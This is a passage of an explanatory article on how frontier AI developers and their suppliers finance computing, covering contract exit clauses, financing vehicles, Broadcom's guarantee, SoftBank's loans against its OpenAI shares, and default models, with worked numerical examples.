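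SpaceX can also end the contract. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if new limits on data centre construction made computing scarce, SpaceX could do so and offer a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the right works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap (IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)).

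The clause protects Anthropic against paying for chips it doesn't need, but exposes it to losing chips it does need, much as a company that borrows for three months at a time risks the lender refusing to renew. However, SpaceX would have to think carefully before using its right. A single customer brought in 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5bn, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. If so, Anthropic accounts for about two thirds of SpaceX's AI segment revenue.

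The exit clause also affected disclosure to investors. When the SEC's staff asked in May why SpaceX had not filed the contracts, its lawyers answered that a business could not be "substantially dependent" on contracts with a 90-day exit. Investors learned the October terms from Anthropic's filing.

### What a fixed payment is worth as debt

The original SpaceX price happens to be $15bn a year. If Anthropic had committed to pay it for five years with no way out, the contract would have been equivalent to a loan of about $57bn. The formula for the present value of a payment C, made at the end of each of n years, at an interest rate r, is:

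PV = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

If a developer commits to pay $15bn a year for five years, the payments total $75bn in cash. Discounted at 10% a year, they are worth $13.6bn, $12.4bn, $11.3bn, $10.2bn and $9.3bn today, or about $57bn in total. The developer therefore has roughly the same fixed bill as one that borrows $57bn at 10% and repays it in five equal annual payments.

The choice of interest rate is a judgement, but it has a fairly small effect on the contract's debt equivalent. This is $58bn at the 9% that Anthropic pays on Broadcom's notes and $53bn at the 13% it would pay while in breach. A right to cancel has a much larger effect: if the contract can be cancelled at any time with 90 days' notice, the same $15bn a year is equivalent to less than $4bn of debt.

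The calculation overstates the burden in one respect, because part of a cloud bill pays for electricity, repairs and staff, which a company that had borrowed to buy chips would pay for separately. The whole $57bn should therefore not be treated as cash that the developer received and spent.

### How fixed costs magnify a fall in revenue

Fixed computing costs also make profit more sensitive to revenue, an effect called operating leverage. Take a developer with revenue of 50, computing costs of 40 and other costs of 5, and let revenue fall by 20%:

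| | Before the fall | Computing all fixed | Half fixed, half moving with revenue | All moving with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Computing | 40 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Other costs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit | 5 | −5 | −1 | 3 |

With fixed computing costs, a 10% fall in revenue wipes out this developer's profit of 5, a 20% fall turns it into a loss of 5, and a 20% rise triples it to 15. Borrowing also magnifies shareholders' gains and losses, and the two effects combine. If the developer also owed interest of 4 a year, it would lose money if revenue fell by more than 2%. This is one reason lenders hesitate to lend to companies with large computing contracts.

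Anthropic's recent results illustrate the opposite risk, of having too little capacity under long contracts. Revenue rose 46.7% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but computing and infrastructure costs rose 77.4%, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). These costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, largely because short-term capacity was expensive. Had they stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1bn in the third quarter instead of a loss. Longer contracts would have made the quarter profitable, but would have left a larger fixed bill in any later quarter when demand was weak.

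### How much Anthropic has committed

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475bn to more than $900bn because they differ in what they include and in their dates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Kahn reached very different totals from the same October filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses the 10 November amendment.

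| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| at least $475bn | purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of computing contracts, plus an estimated $125bn to $150bn of Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $671.5bn | signed computing contracts at face value, with "up to" amounts in full | AIStockWire |
| up to $750bn | cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
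| $900.9bn | all purchase and lease obligations | EconoTimes |

Kahn's two totals differ by $275bn. That is almost exactly the sum of the $125.2bn in rent that Forlini gives for Anthropic's five-year chip leases and the upper estimate of $150bn for Google chips. The $750bn therefore probably includes an estimate that Anthropic left out of its own table of commitments. Forlini's date for the $417bn, the end of 2025, must be wrong, because by Global Data Center Hub's figures Anthropic then had only about $55bn of purchase commitments and $50bn of leases that had not started.

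The $900.9bn is the best figure for most purposes because it is the latest and broadest, but not all of it is firm. In the amendment of 2 November, when the total was $895.4bn, Anthropic said that $213.8bn of it depended on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to find financing, or came with termination rights. For example, $34.9bn of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Weak sales at Anthropic alone don't trigger such conditions. But a slump in demand for AI would probably also make it harder for these suppliers to raise money, so part of the bill might disappear when Anthropic was least able to pay it.

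Anthropic has to pay $70.7bn in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6bn by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. Discounted at 10% a year, the whole amount is worth about $520bn today if Anthropic pays the later part evenly, or about $600bn if it pays everything by 2035. Anthropic's shares are worth about $1.5tn at the listing price, so the commitments, counted as debt, would make up 26% to 29% of the combined total. This is a rough estimate that counts the conditional contracts in full.

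Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. At the end of June, some had signed contracts for about $10.8bn of future revenue, Kahn reports, and many others can leave at short notice. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

The risk from this mismatch depends on revenue growth. Cape Fear Advisors projected two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters to September 2027. If revenue keeps growing 46.7% a quarter, it will total $193.6bn, and the $70.7bn of commitments will equal 37% of it. If the growth rate shrinks each quarter by the same proportion as in the third quarter, revenue will total $81.7bn and the commitments will equal 87% of it, leaving $11bn for everything else. Anthropic's other costs, excluding the donation charge, were about $5.7bn in the third quarter. If they stayed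 at that level, the company would make an operating loss of around $12bn over the four quarters.

Anthropic could bear such a loss for years. The November proceeds raised its cash and short-term investments to around $250bn, enough to pay more than half of its commitments through 2030 without any revenue. Its shareholders' money is therefore the main protection for its suppliers, and would be lost first if growth stalled.

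Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to rivals if it had too little computing capacity and be unable to cover its bills if it had too much. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. The rule is cautious, but outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Anthropic has since increased its purchase and lease commitments roughly ninefold. That increase is consistent with the rule if even the low forecast has risen as quickly.

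### OpenAI's light balance sheet and its critics

AIStockWire counts $730.4bn of signed contracts for OpenAI, more than the $665bn in March. Oracle has about $300bn of that, Microsoft $250bn and Amazon $138bn. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how debt-like they are.

These contracts are different from the spending targets that the press often reports alongside them. IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026) put OpenAI's "liabilities" at $1.4tn in January, but that sum covered eight years of plans and at least some non-binding deals. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600bn by 2030, and its July presentation had $856bn for computing and infrastructure, as Stan reported. None of these changes shows that a supplier agreed to accept less money.

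Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended the approach in January, writing that OpenAI keeps its balance sheet light, works with partners instead of owning data centres, and spreads its contracts over several suppliers and types of chip. "Capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals," she wrote. If that is accurate, OpenAI can slow down before most of the payments fall due. The AMD deal fits her description, since only the first of its six gigawatts is a binding purchase.

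Critics reply that the arrangement mostly postpones the cost. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations credits Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with persuading suppliers to raise the money up front, and told IFR that these deals are now coming due. Banks pitching for OpenAI's business estimated in January that more than $80bn of deferred commitments would fall due in 2026. OpenAI said the estimates "aren't accurate".

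OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that the banks' estimates of its computing bills were too high. It expects revenue of about $35bn and cash burn of $45bn in 2026, so its cash spending should be around $80bn. Some of that has to go to staff and advertising, which leaves less than $80bn for computing. Either the banks overestimated the bills, or OpenAI managed to delay some of them, as Friar's account implies it can.

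But the timing of the cash burn supports the critics. OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Next Web reports. To reach $45bn for the year, it would have to burn nearly $14bn in each remaining quarter. A company whose spending rises that fast needs new money quickly, even with no debt to repay. Staged contracts help only if OpenAI can stop at the right stage, and it is not publicly known whether its contracts with Oracle and Microsoft allow that. The registration statement it filed confidentially in June should settle much of this once it is public.

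No supplier is publicly known to have reduced what a frontier developer owes under a signed computing contract. Where companies have renegotiated contracts, the amounts have grown. The maximum under Anthropic's contract with SpaceX nearly tripled within six months, and the earliest date for giving notice was postponed from August to January. Amazon's contract with OpenAI grew from $38bn to $138bn.

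IFR thinks reductions would be harder to negotiate because investors have already criticised some suppliers for depending so heavily on OpenAI, and some of Oracle's bondholders have sued the company. A supplier's own lenders may also be relying on the developer's payments. In the $35bn chip deal that Broadcom largely guaranteed, for example, Anthropic's lease payments will repay the lenders, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. To pay less rent, Anthropic would have to persuade those lenders as well as the company that owns the chips.

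## Borrowing by suppliers, financing vehicles and shareholders

The lenders in that $35bn chip deal lent to a financing vehicle, a separate company that exists to borrow, buy assets such as chips, and lease them to a user. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom borrowed the money, but Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Cloud companies also borrow to build data centres for developers, and some shareholders borrow to buy developers' shares. A developer can therefore depend on a great deal of debt without taking out any loans itself.

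### How a financing vehicle works

Suppose a developer needs chips that cost $10bn and wants to rent them.

1. Investors put $1bn of equity into a new company, the vehicle.
2. Lenders buy $9bn of the vehicle's notes. Of these, $7.5bn are senior notes paying 6% and $1.5bn are junior notes paying 9%.
3. The vehicle pays the chip supplier $10bn and owns the chips.
4. The developer leases the chips for five years at $2.3bn a year.
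5. The vehicle spends about $2.17bn of each year's rent on interest and repayments. The other $130m or so goes to the equity investors, who also keep the chips when the lease ends.

After five years the lenders have all their money back. The equity investors' return depends on what the chips are worth when the lease ends (their residual value). If the residual value is $1bn, the investors earn about 13% a year. If it is zero, they get back about $670m of the $1bn they invested.

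Lenders to a financing vehicle usually have recourse only to the vehicle, which owns nothing but the chips and the lease. If this collateral falls short, they can't claim anyone else's assets. In return, they don't have to compete with the developer's creditors for the chips, because the developer never owned them.

Suppose the developer pays for two years and then fails. The vehicle still owes $4.76bn on the senior notes and $0.98bn on the junior notes, and it sells the chips to repay them:

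| Chips sell for | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive | Equity investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7bn | $4.76bn | $0.98bn | $1.26bn |
| $5bn | $4.76bn | $0.24bn | 0 |
| $3bn | $3bn | 0 | 0 |

(The vehicle could also claim the unpaid rent from the failed developer, which might bring in a little more.)

The last row changes if the chip supplier has guaranteed the senior notes. The supplier then pays the missing $1.76bn, and the senior lenders lose money only if it fails as well. The lenders can therefore charge a rate that reflects the supplier's credit, which is usually much better than the developer's.

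Some guarantees cover rent, so the supplier pays when the developer doesn't. Others cover residual value, so the supplier pays if the chips sell for less than an agreed amount at the end of the lease. A residual value guarantee can make the lease cheaper. If the senior lenders in the example agree to wait for $2bn of their money until the vehicle sells the chips, the annual rent can fall by about $355m. Somebody then has to take the risk that the five-year-old chips will sell for less than $2bn.

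### The vehicle that owns Anthropic's Google chips

The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced the Anthropic deal in June with Broadcom and its rival Blackstone. They presented it as the start of a platform to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. The first $35bn pays for more than one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts at the same price would cost up to $700bn.

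The vehicle buys chips that Google designs with Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists the notes in the form bankers were marketing shortly before the deal closed. The interest rates are those the *Financial Times* reported afterwards.

| Notes | Size as marketed | Interest | Broadcom's support |
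|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | about 5.75% if guaranteed | yes |
| A2 | $25bn | about 5.75% if guaranteed | yes |
| B | $4.5bn | about 8.5% | none |

If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips brought in too little to cover the debt, any equity investors would lose money first, then the holders of the B notes, then Broadcom. The holders of the A notes would lose money only if Broadcom could not pay.

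The size of Broadcom's guarantee is slightly uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors put it at $29bn, while the A notes totalled $31bn when marketed. The guarantee may be capped below the face value of the notes, leaving their holders exposed to Anthropic for up to $2bn, or the figures may come from different stages of the deal.

Accounts of what the guarantee covers also differ. Smalera described it as support for the chips' residual value. According to the trading platform Webull's summary of Broadcom's later quarterly report, Broadcom will backstop the lease payments for five years. If the rent alone is enough to repay lenders, a rent guarantee is worth more to them than residual-value support, because it protects them as soon as Anthropic misses a payment.

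Broadcom could probably bear the cost for a while. If the guaranteed notes fall due evenly over five years, covering them would cost about $7bn a year, and Broadcom (2026) reported $19.6bn of cash on 3 May. But Broadcom would have to pay the lenders only if Anthropic was in trouble, so it would be losing one of its largest customers at the same time. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called the deal a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar ones because Broadcom has less money to fall back on.

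Missed rent might also create debt on Anthropic's own balance sheet. At the reported interest rates, repaying $35bn of notes evenly over five years would take about $42bn of rent. That is also the limit on the notes that Broadcom has agreed to accept from Anthropic to cover chip rent. The match fits an arrangement in which Broadcom pays the vehicle any rent that Anthropic can't, and Anthropic then owes Broadcom the money. It may be a coincidence, though, because Anthropic has other chip leases.

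An investor would struggle to understand the whole deal from any one document. Cape Fear Advisors pieced it together from filings by Google, Broadcom, Apollo and the insurer Athene. Broadcom refers only to "a customer" in its filing on the guarantee, although it names Anthropic in its press release.

The lenders liked the deal enough for Broadcom to try a larger one. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking to raise $60bn to $70bn of senior notes and about $30bn of junior notes for Anthropic and other companies. Junior notes would make up nearly a third of this debt, up from about an eighth in June. If Broadcom again guaranteed only the senior notes, investors would depend on the developers themselves to repay much more of their money.

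### Why xAI's lease counted as SpaceX's debt

xAI also rents chips from investors, but its lease appears in SpaceX's accounts as a loan. SpaceX's debt grew from $14bn to about $23bn during 2025, when xAI's bonds and loans are included. The Information found in the confidential version of SpaceX's prospectus that $4.5bn of the total came from a lease of chips and other equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm.

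Under American accounting rules, a company that sells its chips to a vehicle and leases them back can record a sale only if the vehicle takes control of the chips. The vehicle does not take control if, for example, the company can buy the chips back at a price set in advance, or if the lease covers most of their useful life. These rules can apply even when the vehicle pays the manufacturer directly, because a company that ordered the chips may have controlled them before the vehicle did.

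If a sale-leaseback doesn't count as a sale, accountants call it failed. The chips stay on the seller's balance sheet, and the cash it received is recorded as a loan. The Next Web reported that SpaceX's public prospectus lists failed sale-leasebacks of AI equipment among the company's $9bn of "other financings". The Valor lease is very probably one of these sale-leasebacks.

Anthropic's lease seems to have avoided this because Anthropic had nothing to sell. According to Broadcom, the investors took over existing agreements to buy the equipment, along with the leases to the customer, which would make Anthropic an ordinary lessee.

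Whether a company records a chip deal as a lease or a loan affects its reported debt more than the difference in the amount recorded. Suppose a vehicle pays 100 for chips, the rent is worth 85 today, and everyone expects the resale value to cover the other 15. A tenant records a lease liability of 85 once the chips are ready, while a company with a failed sale-leaseback records a loan of 100. Both pay the same rent to a vehicle that may owe the same lenders, but only the second company reports debt from the deal. Comparing SpaceX's debt with Anthropic's without adding the leases therefore overstates the difference between them.

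Antonio Gracias, Valor's chief executive, is also a director of SpaceX. Because he has an interest on both sides of the Valor lease, its terms may be a poor guide to what an unconnected investor would have charged.

### Oracle's bonds and CoreWeave's chip loans

Under an ordinary cloud contract, the supplier raises the money to build the data centres, and its lenders can claim against its whole business. OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle about $300bn, but Oracle has to build the data centres before most of that money arrives.

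On 2 November 2026 Oracle raised about $9.9bn after costs by selling 86.2m new shares at $116 each, and it also sold about $10bn of bonds. The bonds mature between 2029 and 2046 and pay between 7% and 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Interest on them will come to between $700m and $865m a year. The top rate is higher than the 8.5% on Anthropic's junior chip notes, even though Oracle has an investment-grade rating and Anthropic doesn't. The longer terms of Oracle's bonds explain part of the difference, and the company's heavy existing debt probably explains some of the rest.

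Oracle said on 20 November that it had "all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract. Apart from refinancing, it has promised to raise no more than $20bn of new money from the markets for its investments in the fiscal years 2027 to 2030. The November sales used up that amount, but it is less than 7% of the contract's value. Oracle expects to spend less of its own cash up front because suppliers will lend to it and customers will bring their own hardware or pay in advance.

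Only the supplier loans keep the financing burden off the developer, because OpenAI needs cash sooner if it pays in advance, and it or a financing vehicle has to buy the chips if it brings its own. Oracle's statement concerns its ability to build, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027. If OpenAI's payments fell short before then, Oracle would still owe its bondholders, and its shareholders would take the first losses.

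CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, borrows against its chips. It puts a batch of chips and the customer's contract into a subsidiary, and lenders advance money as the chips arrive. The customer's payments repay the loan over about five years. CoreWeave raised $2.3bn this way in 2023, at about 9.6 percentage points over the benchmark rate, and about $7.5bn in 2024.

In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6bn to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI, at 4 percentage points above the benchmark rate. A month earlier xAI had paid 7 points above the benchmark on its own floating-rate debt. OpenAI, like xAI, was losing money, so much of the difference must come from the chips, the contract and CoreWeave's own business. A developer might therefore prefer a supplier to do the borrowing, because the supplier's lenders charge less than the developer's would, although the supplier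 adds its own profit to the bill.

Some of what suppliers buy makes poor collateral. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that also develops data centres, lost $3.7bn in the third quarter of 2026 on advance payments for equipment at American sites after its plans changed. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that SoftBank had ordered before settling the specifications because of competition for power equipment. It could not get the payments back, though rebates on future purchases might recover up to $2.1bn.

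### SoftBank's loans against its OpenAI shares

SoftBank has also borrowed to buy shares in OpenAI. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told investors in August that it had committed $64.6bn for about 13% of the company (AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026)). SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia and $12.7bn of shares in the phone company T-Mobile in 2025, and in March 2026 it arranged a $40bn bridge loan. The loan is mainly meant to fund the purchase of another $30bn of OpenAI shares (SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)).

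In April SoftBank asked banks for a $10bn margin loan, with its OpenAI shares as collateral. The offered rate was 4.25 percentage points over the benchmark, compared with the 1.5 points SoftBank paid in 2018 for an $8bn loan against its shares in Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. The OpenAI loan looked safe on paper because it came to 9% of SoftBank's stake, which The Next Web calculated was worth about $110bn at the March valuation.

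Lenders still hesitated because a private company was difficult to value, according to a Reuters report cited in The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). SoftBank cut its request to $6bn in May, and its shares fell 8% when the talks stalled in June (Traders Union, *SoftBank shares fall 8% as OpenAI-backed loan talks stall*).

Unlisted shares such as OpenAI's are riskier collateral for a margin loan than listed shares. Suppose a bank lends 10 against shares worth 40 and can demand cash if the loan exceeds 40% of their value. If the shares fall to 20, the loan is 50% of their value, and the borrower has to repay 2 to bring it back to 40%. If the shares are listed, the bank sees the fall as it happens and can sell them the next day if the borrower doesn't pay. OpenAI's shares get a new price only when the company raises money or somebody sells a stake privately.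 Their recorded value could stay at 40 for months and then drop in one step to 8, which is less than the loan, and the bank would have to find a private buyer for a very large holding.

In May, The Next Web (2026) suggested that lenders might have been cautious about an unfamiliar kind of collateral, or might have thought OpenAI's official valuation was too high. Investors have since bought $11bn of new shares at a price that values OpenAI at $1.25tn, which favours the first explanation. But OpenAI could choose when to sell those shares, and a bank selling shares after a default could not expect the same price.

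SoftBank revived a $10bn loan backed by its OpenAI shares in July by adding a corporate guarantee. The guarantee gave the banks recourse to everything else SoftBank owns if the shares didn't cover the debt, so they no longer needed to agree on OpenAI's value (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). SoftBank signed the two-year loan in August with five arrangers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. It has to add cash or repay early in some circumstances, such as a sharp fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred stock (金融界, 2026, *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款*).

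The guarantee is worth less if SoftBank's other assets fall in value along with OpenAI. SoftBank's most important listed holding is Arm, a chip designer that also does well when AI companies spend. SoftBank has borrowed about $25bn against its Arm shares, and its own share price has roughly halved since early June. Makiko Yoshimura, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, considers Arm's credit sound but OpenAI very vulnerable.

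SoftBank and S&P also measure SoftBank's debt differently. Goto put net debt at 13% of the value of SoftBank's holdings at the end of June, well below its 25% limit. S&P's ratio, which includes loans backed by shares in the companies SoftBank owns, was 33% at the end of March (Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*). The figures are three months apart, and Arm's share price rose in between, but much of the gap comes from those loans. SoftBank leaves them out because it normally expects lenders to have recourse only to the shares, which is not the case for a loan that SoftBank has guaranteed.

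SoftBank has made its debt safer by extending its maturity. In September it arranged an $11.9bn two-year loan from around 20 banks (Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026)). The same month it announced that it would repay the last $25.9bn of its bridge loan six months early (SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026)). It also sold $10bn of dollar bonds and ¥1tn (about $6.5bn) of yen bonds that quarter. Including the margin loan, the new borrowing came to about $38bn, so SoftBank had replaced the bridge loan with other debt.

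SoftBank's financing costs on all its debt more than doubled to ¥462bn (about $3bn) in the third quarter, when it lost ¥1.1tn, against a profit a year earlier (Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026)). SoftBank earns no interest on its investment in OpenAI, so it has to pay its lenders from other sources. Reuters describes it as counting on its holdings to gain more in value than it pays in interest.

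### A developer without debt in an indebted chain

OpenAI's accounts show the money from SoftBank as equity with no repayment date, and that is correct. But part of that money came from banks that do have a repayment date. An invented example shows how far a developer's own balance sheet can differ from the chain around it, in billions of dollars:

| Who raises the money | For what | Total | Of which debt |
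|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | the developer's shares | 20 | 12 |
| Financing vehicle | chips for the developer | 50 | 45 |
| Cloud company | data centres for the developer | 30 | 20 |
| Developer | nothing more | 0 | 0 |

The developer reports no debt from any of this and is funded entirely by equity, but 77 of the 100 that people have raised based on its prospects is debt. Adding these debts to the developer's computing commitments would mostly count the same money twice, because the vehicle repays its notes from the developer's rent. Anthropic's $35bn vehicle, for example, makes lenders dependent on its commitments but doesn't add another $35bn to what Anthropic has to pay.

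The developer is safer than if it had borrowed the 77 itself. Neither SoftBank's banks nor Oracle's bondholders can demand anything from OpenAI. If OpenAI's value halved, SoftBank might have to find cash within days, but OpenAI would owe no new payment.

This borrowing puts the developer at risk later, when it needs more money or chips. A shareholder that is selling assets to repay its banks can't buy into the next funding round. A cloud company that pays 8% on its bonds has to charge more for the next data centre, or may be unable to build it. OpenAI is more exposed to these risks than Anthropic, because it expects to keep burning cash and one of its largest shareholders is already borrowing heavily.

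### What falling chip rents would do to the collateral

Chips are worth roughly what people will pay to rent them over their remaining life, minus the cost of running them. In the earlier example, the vehicle owes $5.74bn after two years. If the chips lose value evenly over five years, they are worth $6bn by then, only slightly more than the debt. If the developer then failed, a further 5% fall in the chips' value would leave the junior lenders short, and a fall of about 21% would start to cause losses for the senior lenders.

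Chip values can fall by a larger percentage than rents. If a quarter of the market rent pays for electricity, cooling and staff, and those costs stay the same, a 20% fall in rent leaves the chips' owner with 27% less. Rents have fallen by much more than that before. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, rented for around $8 an hour at the height of that year's shortage and for $2 to $3 two years later. A lender that valued its collateral using the 2023 rent would have greatly overestimated it.

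Any fall in chip rents in late 2026 would start from a tight market, in which Anthropic had recently been paying extra for short-term capacity. A modest fall would remove a premium that careful lenders had not counted on. A fall below the rents in the long contracts would matter more, because the financing vehicles' tenants would then be paying more than the market price, and if one failed, its chips would rent for less than they had under its lease.

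Lenders usually reply that they are lending against the contract, with the chips as secondary protection. The tenant owes the same rent whatever happens to market prices. Each payment also reduces the loan, so a fall in prices in year four puts much less money at risk than one in year two. Where a supplier such as Broadcom has guaranteed the notes, a senior lender can ignore chip prices as long as the supplier stays solvent.

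This is a good answer as long as the tenant can pay. Anthropic had around $250bn in cash and short-term investments after its listing, enough to cover several years of rent on the $35bn deal, so a fall in rents alone would be unlikely to cost lenders to the deal's financing vehicle much. The prices of the notes reflect confidence that lenders will be repaid. Holders of the B notes earn about 2.75 percentage points more than the guaranteed lenders. If they expected to recover nothing after a default, that extra would compensate them for only about a 2.5% chance of default each year.

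The reply is weaker for lenders to CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI, and weaker still for junior lenders if the August financing went ahead as described. Much also depends on why rents fall. The collateral loses value whenever chips become cheaper. But if they are cheaper because factories have made more of them, developers can add capacity for less and are more likely to pay their existing rent. If they are cheaper because customers are buying less AI, the tenants run short of money at the same time.

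## What failure looks like for a company with little debt

A developer that runs short of money can end up in bankruptcy without ever having taken out a loan, because suppliers with overdue invoices are creditors too. Three of them can force a company into bankruptcy if it has generally stopped paying its bills on time and owes them a total of about $21,000 or more in unsecured, undisputed debt.

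A company funded only by shareholders, with few long contracts, can usually fail without going to court. Quibi, a video service that raised $1.75bn, closed in 2020 about six months after its launch, with roughly $350m left to return to investors. Closing would cost OpenAI more, because its computing contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Too little value or too little cash

Economists who study default usually start from Robert Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974). Merton imagined a company whose assets are worth V, a value that moves at random, and which has to repay a single loan of D in T years. The company defaults if V is below D on that date. The chance of default is:

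P = N(−d), where d = [ln(V ÷ D) + (r − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the safe interest rate, and σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning how much their value typically moves in a year. The formula assumes that the assets grow at the safe rate on average. This is convenient for pricing loans but makes P a rough guide to real defaults. For a company worth 100, with a volatility of 80% and a safe rate of 4%, P is about 21% if it has to repay 40 in a year, about 0.03% if it has to repay 5, and zero if it has no loan.

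That zero, which implies that a company without debt can't go bankrupt, depends on Merton's assumptions that the company has no bills to pay before its loan falls due and that investors know what its assets are worth. A frontier developer has to pay staff and suppliers every month, and it can't pay them with revenue it hopes to earn years from now. It defaults when its cash, plus what customers and investors pay in, falls short of the payments due, which can happen while V is still far above D.

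If V really is that high and investors can tell, somebody should buy new shares, or the whole company, before the cash runs out. If investors can't judge the company's value, a developer that urgently needs money looks as if it is hiding bad news, and it has little time to persuade them otherwise. A cash shortage also lowers V as staff and customers leave. *When Do Firms Default?*, Sergei Davydenko's study of American companies with bonds, found that low asset values explained most defaults, and that cash shortages mattered mainly when raising outside money was difficult. That condition matters a great deal for a company that has to raise money every year.

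Computing contracts make raising money harder still. Suppose a developer will be worth 100 if it raises 30 now and nothing if it doesn't, and its suppliers have claims of 80. New investors would put in 30 and get back only 20, because the suppliers would take 80 of the 100. So they refuse, even though spending 30 to save 100 would benefit the investors and suppliers as a group. In 1977 Stewart Myers described this problem, now called debt overhang, in companies with loans, but signed contracts can cause it too. If the suppliers cut their claims to 50, the investors can get 50 for their 30, and the suppliers get 50 instead of nothing.

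### What companies try before going to court

A company running out of cash usually cuts its own spending first. OpenAI has a lot to cut in principle, since research was more than half of its costs in 2025. It can stop training runs and marketing within weeks, but it must still pay for the computing it has already ordered. A developer that stops training also loses customers to rivals within a year or so.

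The developer then asks suppliers to accept lower payments or wait longer for them. Suppliers that also own shares have more reason to agree, because they lose as both suppliers and shareholders if the developer fails. The Next Web reported that about 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue goes to related parties such as Microsoft. Oracle isn't known to hold a stake in OpenAI, and it has its own bondholders to pay.

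New investors may require those concessions before they put money in, probably in a down round. If nobody will invest at a price the shareholders accept, the company looks for a buyer. It usually files for court protection last, because filing frightens off customers and staff. Companies often try several of these at once.

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, cut its costs, renegotiated its bills and raised new money within a few months in 2024. The Information reported that in the first quarter it had revenue of less than $5m and lost more than $30m, and that it owed close to $100m to cloud companies and other suppliers. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March. In June a group of investors that included Sean Parker put in about $80m. According to The Information, suppliers forgave about $100m of unpaid bills and released Stability from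 about $300m of future payments.

Stability's suppliers gave up more than its new investors put in, as we would expect from the debt overhang example. Most of its trouble came from suppliers' bills, and the company survived without going to court. But Stability was much smaller than a frontier developer, and suppliers can write off $400m more easily than the $300bn that OpenAI has promised Oracle.

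### Hiring the team and leaving the company

In 2024, three other developers struggled with the cost of training models and made deals that resembled sales. In each case, a large company hired the founders and much of the research team and paid to license the models, but did not buy the company. The sums come from press reports at the time.

| Developer | Money raised | Hired by | Reported payment | What investors reportedly received |
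|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5bn | Microsoft | about $650m | 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment |
| Adept | about $415m | Amazon | about $330m | roughly their investment |
| Character.AI | about $190m | Google | about $2.7bn | a price 2.5 times the last valuation |

Inflection raised $1.3bn nine months before Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft paid about $620m for a licence and about $30m for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. If early investors got 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times, they received about $1.8bn. Microsoft's payment covers little more than a third of that, so the rest would have had to come from unspent cash or the value of shares they kept.

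Character.AI was growing, and its investors made a good profit. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later said that training the most capable models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. Google's payment bought out the investors, and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 staff moved to Google. The rest stayed at Character.AI, which would build on other developers' models.

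The large companies avoided taking on the startups' liabilities and hoped to avoid a merger review, but Britain's competition authority reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it. Investors got at least their money back because the startups owed little to anyone else.

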